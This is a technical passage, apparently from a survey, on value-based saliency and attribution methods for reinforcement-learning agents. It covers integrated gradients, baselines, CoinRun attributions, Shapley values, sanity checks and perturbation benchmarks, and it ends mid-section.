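Some researchers use value gradients to train agents, not just to inspect them. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that ignore distracting backgrounds. Their critic outputs Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The method computes a map of Q, keeps the top 5% of values (2% in two of the tasks) and turns the map into a mask M of ones and zeros. The critic then has an extra training objective, a consistency loss:

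$$L_C=\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,\,a))^2\big],$$

where s ⊙ M is the image with everything outside the mask set to zero. The loss pushes the critic to give the same estimate with or without the masked-out pixels. A second objective trains the network to predict the mask from an altered copy of the image, such as one blended with an unrelated photograph.

The maps come from guided backpropagation, and the mask keeps the highest values rather than the largest absolute values, so this does not test magnitude alone. The network's first layer also uses 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 2, which can produce a grid of noise.

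Bertoin and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies, for instance to make a figure walk or to balance a pole, in front of a plain background. They then tested the agents with new backgrounds and, in a harder version, also replaced the ground and shadows. The table gives average scores over five tasks. The standard algorithm is soft actor-critic, which is widely used for continuous movements.

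| Training | Original scene | New background | New background and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The best competing method scored 468 in the hardest test. But the agent did not have an advantage in one of three altered scenes of a robotic peg-insertion task, where it scored −72 and the best competitor scored 17.

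*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from recorded images without rewards and receive a task only afterwards. The image-processing part of the network learns to predict what happens next and which action the agent took. It does this from both the full image and a masked copy that keeps only the pixels with the largest value gradients. Averaged over four sets of recordings, the method scored 453 on tasks with a two-legged walker, while the best competitor scored 401. With a four-legged body the scores were 355 and 266, and with a robot arm they were nearly equal, at 41 and 40.

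One ablation removed the prediction tasks. For one set of recordings, this lowered the walker's score from 439 to 345 and the four-legged body's from 485 to 352, but a running cheetah's only from 602 to 600. A second ablation isolated the effect of the masks by varying the weight of the masked images in training. With a weight of zero, which keeps the prediction tasks on full images, the walker scored 341. It scored 439 at a weight of 0.5 and 396 at a weight of 1. The walker's benefit therefore came from the masked images rather than the prediction tasks themselves.

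These gains show that the masks are useful for training, but not that the maps are accurate. A mask can make an agent ignore a changing background by keeping enough of the body and removing enough of the background, even if it misranks the pixels by their influence on the critic. Bertoin and colleagues also chose the mask size after a quick look at the results, so the method includes human judgement of what mattered in the scene.

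The maps from Bertoin and colleagues' agents were sharper than those of other agents, but the consistency loss changes the critic to fit its map by training it to rely on the pixels the map marks. The researchers acknowledge that the earliest maps have no particular reason to mark important pixels.

They also combined two earlier methods whose training objectives resemble theirs but don't use maps of Q. The combination scored 401 in the hardest test, against 747 for their method, which suggests that the content of the maps helps. A more direct test would be to train agents with random masks of the same size, with masks from another agent, and with exact outlines of the body from the simulator. If random masks worked as well as the maps, the gain would come from hiding pixels in general. Better results with the exact outlines would mean that the maps miss something useful.

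An agent's score could rise a lot even if its critic relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a CoinRun critic relies on the end wall and its map correctly marks the wall. Training on masks from this map would strengthen that reliance, and the agent might also cope better with new backgrounds. As long as the coin stays next to the wall, no one could tell from the score that the mask omits the coin.

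## Signed attribution measured from a baseline

A gradient describes how V responds to tiny changes in a frame, so it can't show how much of V depends on a coin. To measure that, a researcher can compare V for the frame with V for a reference, called the baseline, and divide the difference among the pixels. A pixel's share is positive if it helped raise V relative to the baseline and negative if it helped lower V. The sign therefore has a clearer meaning than it does on a plain gradient map. But the result depends on which baseline and which rule for dividing the difference the researcher chooses.

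### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known rule. Let x be the frame and x′ the baseline. As α runs from 0 to 1, the image

$$x(\alpha)=x'+\alpha\,(x-x')$$

fades from the baseline into the real frame. By the chain rule, V changes along the way at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{d\alpha}=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)}.$$

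Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives V(x) − V(x′). On the right side, each pixel's term becomes its attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)}d\alpha,\qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=V(x)-V(x').$$

The attributions therefore add up to the change in V, a property called completeness. Completeness also holds for networks with rectified linear units, even though their slopes jump at the cut-offs.

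According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the sign and size of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of −0.3 is a loss of 0.3 in the units of V, and a researcher can add up the attributions of all the pixels in an object. Sundararajan and colleagues added up attributions in this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

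Integrated gradients also deals with saturation. For V = 1 − e^(−3s), the gradient at s = 1 was only 0.15, although V would fall by 0.95 without the coin. With "no coin" (s = 0) as the baseline, the attribution is

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 3e^{-3\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1-e^{-3}\approx 0.95.$$

Most of this comes from the steep early part of the path, which the plain gradient misses.

Software approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the right total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to V(x) − V(x′) and using more steps if they don't. With ten steps, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the coin's attribution is only 0.81. With 100 steps, it is 0.94. Taking the ten slopes from the middle of each interval instead of the end gives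 0.95.

### The choice of baseline

The usual baseline for images is a black frame. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels score zero however strongly V depends on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution for this reason. It also gives a medical example in which the baseline for blood sugar is 0. A patient whose blood sugar is 0 then gets an attribution of 0 for it, although that level would be fatal.

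The same thing would happen with the square that encodes vertical speed in the original version of CoinRun. The square is black when the character falls at full speed, so its attribution measured from a black baseline would be zero at that moment.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. A black image often meets both conditions for a classifier, but it suits a critic less well. There is no reason for V to be zero on a black frame, and training doesn't determine V there because the frame never occurs in the game.

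For the contrast detector, V = V₀ − (p − b)², the attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The hazard lowers V by 0.25 both when it is dark on a light background (p = 0.2, b = 0.7) and when it is bright on a dark background (p = 0.8, b = 0.3). With a uniform baseline of brightness u, integrated gradients assigns −(p − u)(p − b) to the hazard and (b − u)(p − b) to the background.

| Baseline | Dark hazard | Its background | Bright hazard | Its background |
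|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (u = 0) | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.40 | +0.15 |
| White (u = 1) | −0.40 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| Same scene without the hazard | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Each pair adds up to −0.25, as completeness requires. But with a black baseline, the dark hazard still has a positive attribution, so integrated gradients doesn't solve the contrast problem by itself. Changing the baseline to white flips the sign.

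Sundararajan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were negative inside the lesions and positive around their edges, although the whole lesion is a symptom. They inferred that the network focuses on the boundary.

Only the scene without the hazard, used as the baseline, gives the right sign in both cases. Every pixel outside the hazard is the same in both images and scores zero, so the scores of the hazard's pixels add up to V with the hazard minus V without it. A researcher can get that total by running the critic on both images, so integrated gradients only adds information about how the total is divided among the hazard's pixels.

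When no such scene is available, there are several substitutes, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a weakness in each. One is to set every pixel to the extreme value farthest from its actual one, which ensures that every pixel differs from the baseline but leaves a lot of information about the image in it. A blurred copy of the image removes detail in a way people find intuitive, but pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change and so get little credit. With random noise, some baseline pixels match the image by chance, so it is better to average the attributions over many noisy baselines.

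The same averaging works with real images as baselines, which for an agent could be frames from its own play. The attributions would then add up to V for the current frame minus the average V over the sampled frames, and that average is a sensible reference for a critic. The images along the path would still be unrealistic, since each is a blend of two frames.

The straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no other single path always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that such proofs assume a type of method from the start, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

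### Signed and unsigned steps

The entropy-regularized method of Myana and colleagues also follows a path from a black image, but it divides each step differently. If the output changes by δf at a step, pixel i receives wᵢ δf, with

$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient at that step. A small τ gives nearly everything to the pixels with the steepest gradients, and a large τ spreads the change evenly. The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds.

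Squaring removes the sign of each gradient, but a pixel's final attribution can still be negative if the pixel had large weights at steps where the output fell. At a given step, the attributions of all pixels take the sign of δf, so a negative attribution doesn't mean that the pixel itself pushed the output down.

The signed variant, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient, matched object outlines better on a measure of overlap. But it correctly classified only 49% to 53% of all pixels as object or background, against 60% to 71% for the unsigned version. It was also worse at finding pixels whose removal lowers a classifier's confidence. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.70 to 0.80 with the signs and 0.33 to 0.56 without them. Myana and colleagues conclude that the sign of the final attribution is meaningful, but that the sign of the gradient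 at each step is not the main reason a map is good.

They also report that the unsigned maps are far more stable than those of standard integrated gradients. On one measure, small changes to the image altered the unsigned maps 1,600 to 16,000 times less. However, that measure depends on the overall size of the attributions, so it favours a method that spreads them thinly over many pixels. On a measure that corrects for size, the unsigned maps were 4 to 84 times more stable.

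These tests used image classifiers, where the score for the predicted class mostly rises as the image fades in from black. V can also fall, which is a problem for the signed variant. As the dark hazard and its light background fade in, V falls at every step, and the gradients for the hazard and the background are always equal in size. The unsigned version attributes −0.125 to each. The signed variant attributes −0.125 to the hazard and +0.125 to the background, which reverses the signs from standard integrated gradients and gives a total of 0 instead of −0.25. Anyone who adapts the signed variant to a critic would have to correct for this.

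### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues avoided the black frame by applying integrated gradients to a hidden layer. They trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. Its network had five convolutional layers, and they chose the third, where the features were easiest to interpret. Many of that layer's 32 channels responded to recognizable things such as coins, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms.

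Let A(x) be the activations of this layer and F the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The baseline is zero for every activation, and the attributions add up to V(x) − F(0). Zero has a natural meaning for a feature detector, namely that it has found nothing. The layer's rectified linear units also prevent negative activations, so an attribution's sign is simply the sign of the average slope. F(0) was of the same order as the average V.

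The coin is the only reward, so Hilton and colleagues interpret V as the probability of completing the level, discounted for time. A positive attribution is "good news" because it raises this estimate, and a negative one is "bad news". They approximated the integral with ten steps, from 0.1 to 1. In the coin example, the same steps gave 0.81 instead of 0.95, so the sizes may be somewhat off wherever the network saturates.

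To avoid displaying 32 separate maps, they grouped the channels by non-negative matrix factorization. They took a few thousand frames from play and arranged the attributions in a matrix X, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. The method then finds two smaller matrices, neither with negative entries, whose product is close to X:

$$X\approx WH.$$

Each row of H is a mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each mixture at each position. Since attributions can be negative, Hilton and colleagues first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most mixtures consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the method in effect selected the channels that mattered most for V.

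In one example, they reduced the layer to four features. They looked at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly and labelled the features buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Such labels are approximate. A coin feature, for instance, also responded to the speed square in the corner when the character was running right at full speed.

Attribution was concentrated. In the example frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes objects by small configurations of pixels. In their full interface, they spread each attribution over nearby positions so that strong ones cover a larger area of the screen.

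The maps helped to explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, moved too far to the right and hit the saw when it came back into view. The researchers also looked for moments when an action turned out unusually well or badly compared with the critic's estimate, and found two "hallucinations":

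- V jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The network had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin.
- V dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step. The character, in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had set off the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also in view but accounted for less of the drop.

Neither lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. No coin was there, so "good news" refers to the critic's estimate and not to the level itself.

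To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to make it blind to one feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction among the 32 channels, the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the component along v from the activations. They built P into the weights of the next layer and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by the object it hit.

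| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the intended effects and hardly any others. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise to 0.97%. The edits also show that the actor depends on features the researchers found through the critic, because an agent without a working buzzsaw feature ran into more buzzsaws.

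Removing the feature made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Failures rose 39% as much as they did when the buzzsaws were invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this figure to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edits also don't test the signs of the attributions, because a channel with the wrong sign on every map would still have been a good one to remove.

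### Fewer levels, fewer readable features

The method depended on training the agent on varied levels. With only 100 training levels, V rose smoothly over the course of a level, which suggests that the agent had memorized how long each level takes, and the attributions fell on irrelevant background objects. To measure the effect, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents at each of seven different training-set sizes. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features was interpretable. The table shows the averages.

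| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough, but they call this highly unproven. Two researchers judged subjectively whether each feature was interpretable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess the number of training levels from the shape of V. One criterion for interpretability was whether the attributions made sense, so the scores are not independent evidence that the attributions were correct.

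### Signs that remained unexplained

Even in the well-trained agent, some signs were unexpected. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, but in one frame the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at a neighbouring one. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was collinearity. Another possibility is that later layers compare neighbouring positions in the hidden layer, much as an edge detector compares neighbouring pixels, so that activation at one position raises V and activation at the next lowers it.

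Frames with extreme outputs were even stranger. In the frame with the imagined buzzsaw, most features had large attributions of both signs, and the chosen groups of channels did not account for a significant part of the attribution. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation but suggest that features may interact in more complicated ways in such frames. They also note that the factorization gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames have little influence on the groups.

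Langosco and colleagues cite this result when they explain why they don't rely on the signs in their own maps. But their maps show raw pixel gradients, with no baseline and no hidden layer. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel i is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i},$$

where a_k is a hidden activation. An unexpected sign can come from either factor. If the critic has learned a negative weight for walls, the first factor is negative. If brightening a dark saw makes the saw detector respond less, the second is. Hilton and colleagues multiply the average slope of F by the activation itself, which is never negative, so the second cause can't flip the signs on their maps. Their finding is good evidence that odd signs can arise after the network has detected its objects. It provides no evidence about how often contrast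 flips the sign of a pixel gradient.

### Blurring and masking

A researcher can also skip gradients altogether by changing part of the frame and running the critic again. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small spot at a time. If I is the frame, A a blurred copy of it and M a soft-edged spot centred on one pixel, the altered frame and the score are

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M,\qquad S=\tfrac12\big(V(I)-V(I')\big)^2.$$

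They chose a blur because a plain grey patch adds new edges and colours that the network may respond to. To save time, they tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 pixel frame needed 256 runs.

Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a coin and a buzzsaw with equally strong effects look the same. It also exaggerates strong effects relative to weak ones, because a spot with twice the effect on V gets four times the score. The plain difference V(I) − V(I′) avoids both problems and is negative wherever the visible detail lowers V. For the contrast detector, a blur strong enough to merge the hazard with its background gives −0.25 for both the dark and the bright hazard, so the sign no longer depends on brightness. But, as with the blurred baseline, the middle of a plain wall scores near zero even if V depends on it, because blurring it changes almost nothing.

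The critic's maps changed during play. In Breakout, the critic responded little until the agent started to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Within 20 frames, it responded strongly to the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70. In Space Invaders, it responded to an alien that the agent was about to hit. Both patterns suggest that V was rising in expectation of points, but the score can't confirm this because squaring removes the sign.

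These agents had a memory and the researchers blurred only the latest frame, so an object can score low because the network still has information about it from earlier frames. In Pong, the map often marked the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent.

Masking applies the same idea to whole objects. For example, the researcher paints over a coin with the surrounding background and subtracts the new V from the old one. This gives one signed number for the coin, which is easier to interpret than thousands of numbers for individual pixels.

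Removing one object at a time can mislead when the objects' effects on V aren't additive. Suppose V rises by 2 points if a coin or a wall is in view, and no further if both are. In a frame with both, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0. If V instead rises by 2 points only when both are in view, removing either one lowers V by 2, so the scores total 4, twice the actual rise.

### Shapley values

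Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by averaging over every order in which the features could appear. If v(C) is the output when the network has only the features in the set C, and there are n features, feature i receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

The coin and the wall each get 1 point in both examples, and Shapley values always add up to the whole change. They can differ from integrated gradients, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the entire output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

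The formula requires an output for frames with missing features, and there are two common ways to define it. The marginal way fills in a missing feature with values from other frames, regardless of which features are present. The conditional way takes values only from frames that match the features that are present. If a coin is always next to a wall, the conditional way fills in a missing wall when the coin is present.

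Suppose the end of the level is in view in 10% of frames. The table shows the Shapley values of the coin and the wall for the four critics that fitted the training data equally well.

| Critic's weights (coin, wall) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 3, −1 | 2.7, −0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 2, 0 | 1.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 1.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The marginal values reveal the weights, but computing them requires frames with a coin and no wall, which never occur in training. The conditional values can be computed from frames like those in training, but they can't distinguish the four critics.

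Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use the conditional way, because an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that the choice may depend on the user. The marginal way is better for someone who wants to know whether a critic relies on the coin or the wall, if the game can draw the unusual frames.

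### What a share of V explains

The same researchers, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, had already argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that Shapley values for V explain only a prediction. Their example is an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so V is always 0, and every square on the board gets a Shapley value of 0. Yet in the position they show, the opponent has two marks in a row, and the agent has to see them to block the third.

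Their 2025 paper separates the agent's behaviour, the outcome and the prediction of the outcome. In its example, a car follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the true value is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. The table shows the shares attributed to direction and distance under the conditional way of handling missing features. The last row follows from the paper's definitions.

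| What the values explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car makes | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Points the car actually collects | 0 | +2.5 |
| V, the predicted points | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the road sign lowers the prediction from the average of 8.5 to 8, so both features get negative shares of V. But the sign does no harm, because the car would also collect 8 points without it. It only shows that the destination is still far away. At the second junction, the sign is worth 5 points to the car but raises V by only 0.5. Even a correct signed attribution of V can therefore be very different from how much a feature helps or hurts the agent.

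Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the output when features are missing and another to produce the Shapley values directly. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where nobody can compute the exact values to check the result.

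A CoinRun frame has 12,288 inputs, far more than 36, but grouping the pixels into objects makes the problem manageable. Ten objects give 1,024 combinations, so a researcher could have the game draw every one and compute the exact Shapley values for V. Some of these frames would still look unlike any frame in training, such as one with a coin hanging in the air because its platform has been removed.

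## Testing whether a map is faithful to the agent

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some attribution maps of an image classifier look strikingly similar to the output of an edge filter, which marks outlines without using a network or training data. A map might therefore highlight a coin only because the coin has an outline, and nobody can rule this out by looking at the map. To test for faithfulness, researchers scramble the network's weights, cover parts of the frame or change the game, and check whether the map or the agent responds as it should.

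### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed the map. A map that stays the same can't depend on anything the network learned. In the main version of the test, they randomized the output layer first and then worked back toward the input, one block of layers at a time. Their largest network, the image classifier Inception v3, took 17 steps. They compared each new map with the original, partly by rank correlation, which depends on how the pixels rank by value and not on the exact values.

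Plain gradient maps changed substantially as the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation did not visibly change, even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the signs were kept. The correlation stayed high if absolute values were used, and a bird in one photograph was still recognizable after several steps of randomization.

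This happens because both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. Suppose a coin's pixels have a brightness of 0.9, the background's have 0.1, and the slopes are pure noise of equal strength everywhere. The signed scores average zero on both the coin and the background, but the absolute scores are on average nine times larger on the coin. The coin therefore stands out on the map even though the network has learned nothing.

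Plain gradients avoid this multiplication, but they can still show outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at the pixel in row i and column j is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where w holds the filter's weights and a is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge they differ, and so does the gradient.

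In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized them with over 95% accuracy. These networks could only guess on new images. Their gradient maps differed a lot from those of networks trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. A researcher could adapt this test to a critic by shuffling the returns among recorded frames and training the critic to memorize them.

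A map that fails these tests is not evidence about what the network learned. Passing them proves much less, because random noise generated from the network's weights would also pass.

Whether a method fails the test may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Rosynski and colleagues, who got their cleanest maps from guided backpropagation, also dispute the original finding that it fails the test. There is more agreement about plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backpropagated gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.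 The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier.

For a value map, the most informative step is to randomize only the layers that produce V. If the map stays the same, it shows what the layers shared with the actor detect but not how V depends on it. This test can also miss a change of sign if the map shows absolute gradients. If the new output weights were the exact negatives of the old ones, V would become −V and coins would lower the predicted value instead of raising it, but the map would look identical.

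Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents*, ran the randomization test on agents using 1,000 frames from each of four games. They tested five methods that change parts of the frame and measure the effect on the output. Most of the maps depended clearly on the learned weights, but those from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer. Using black spots instead of blurred ones hardly helped. Scoring each spot by its effect on one action, instead of on all actions together, largely fixed the problem.

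A short calculation suggests why. The original score is half the sum of the squared changes in all the outputs. Let Δh be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer. If the output weights for n actions are random with variance σ², the average score is

$$\tfrac12\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2 .$$

This average depends on how much the hidden layer changes, but not on how that change affects any particular output. If the weights are Gaussian, a score for nine actions typically differs from the average by about 47%. A score for a single output, such as V, differs by about 141%, so a value map should depend more on the output weights. Huber and colleagues did not test a separate critic.

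### Covering and uncovering pixels

Input degradation tests, such as the deletion test of Llorente and colleagues, cover the highest-ranked pixels and measure the change in the output. Huber and colleagues ran such a test in reverse because covering pixels is too similar to how their five methods make maps. They started with a completely covered frame and uncovered 84 of its 7,056 pixel positions at a time, highest-ranked first. A larger area under the output curve means that the output rose sooner and the ranking was better.

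Their agents were deep Q-networks, which have no separate critic and output a Q-value for each action. Huber and colleagues point out that a Q-value mixes the worth of the state with the worth of the action:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a),$$

where A is the advantage. Suppose that in some frame of Pac-Man the Q-value is 50 for going left and 48 for going right. If covering the score display lowers both by 10, the network's estimate has changed a lot but it still prefers left by 2 points. If covering a ghost raises only the value of going right, to 51, the Q-value for left is the same as before but the network now goes right. The score display matters for the worth of the state and the ghost for the choice of action.

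Huber and colleagues therefore measured two outputs. The first was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the original frame. The second was an estimate of the advantage, the chosen action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. The table gives the average areas for the two outputs, in that order, when the covered pixels were black.

| Method | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
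|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (covers one small patch at a time) | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
| Blurred spots (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA (measures effects specific to one action) | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE (averages over many random masks) | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
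| LIME (fits a linear model to groups of pixels) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

(LIME needs a way to group the pixels. The table shows one of the three that they tested.)

SARFA performed best for the advantage in three of the four games but was mediocre for the Q-value. In the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never marked the score display, although the other methods often did. A player doesn't need the score to choose a move, but the score is a good guide to the state's value. A map can therefore reflect an agent's choice of action faithfully but its value estimate poorly.

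The results also depended heavily on how the test covered the pixels. In Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 for the Q-value when the test used black, but only 0.54 when the test used random pixel values, which was worse than the random ranking's 0.85. Grey patches reversed the pattern, scoring 0.32 when the test used black and 2.98 when it used random values. A good score can therefore come partly from the test and the map altering pixels in a similar way. The results also varied widely between frames, with a standard deviation of 3.2 around the average of 3.08.

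Some areas were negative because the agents sometimes gave a fully covered frame a large negative value. A critic is likely to have similar problems with such unfamiliar frames. Retraining it on them, as in ROAR, would replace the critic that the map describes.

The benchmark did not include gradient maps, so it can't rank them against these methods.

### Changing the game

Covering pixels creates frames that the game would never produce. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead changed the game's state and used the game to render the new frame. They first surveyed how researchers use maps of game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used maps as evidence, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the marked areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support, and none of these were among the 21 claims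 based on gradient maps.

In one of the three supported cases, maps suggested that an agent had memorized its route through Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers added a pellet right next to the route, and the agent ignored it and carried on as in training. Other claims were hard to test. For example, it is unclear what experiment could refute the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

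Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels but not the game state. Blurring the ball is an example, because the game still has the ball in the same place.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under test. Mirroring the bricks in Breakout moves a tunnel to the other side, but it is still a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters the concept under test as well. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position.

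Most attribution methods rely on distortions, while claims about an agent's strategy are usually about the game state. Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the game state directly.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of strong colour around a gap in the bricks in Breakout, that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If this is right, the colour should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the bricks sideways and found that the colour on the tunnel was weaker after left shifts and stronger after right shifts. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. They concluded that the colour depended on the tunnel's location, but gave no correlation for this experiment.

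Their perturbation maps for it show effects on the choice of action in blue and on the value estimate in red, so this result is more direct evidence about V than the others. But an uneven value map could be correct, because an agent that is better at hitting the ball to the right has more to gain from a tunnel on the right. To check this, a researcher would have to let the agent play on from both versions and compare the returns.

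In Amidar, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its position along a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died earlier, but the strength of the colour on the score varied over time in nearly the same way as before. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in colour strength for three kinds of map.

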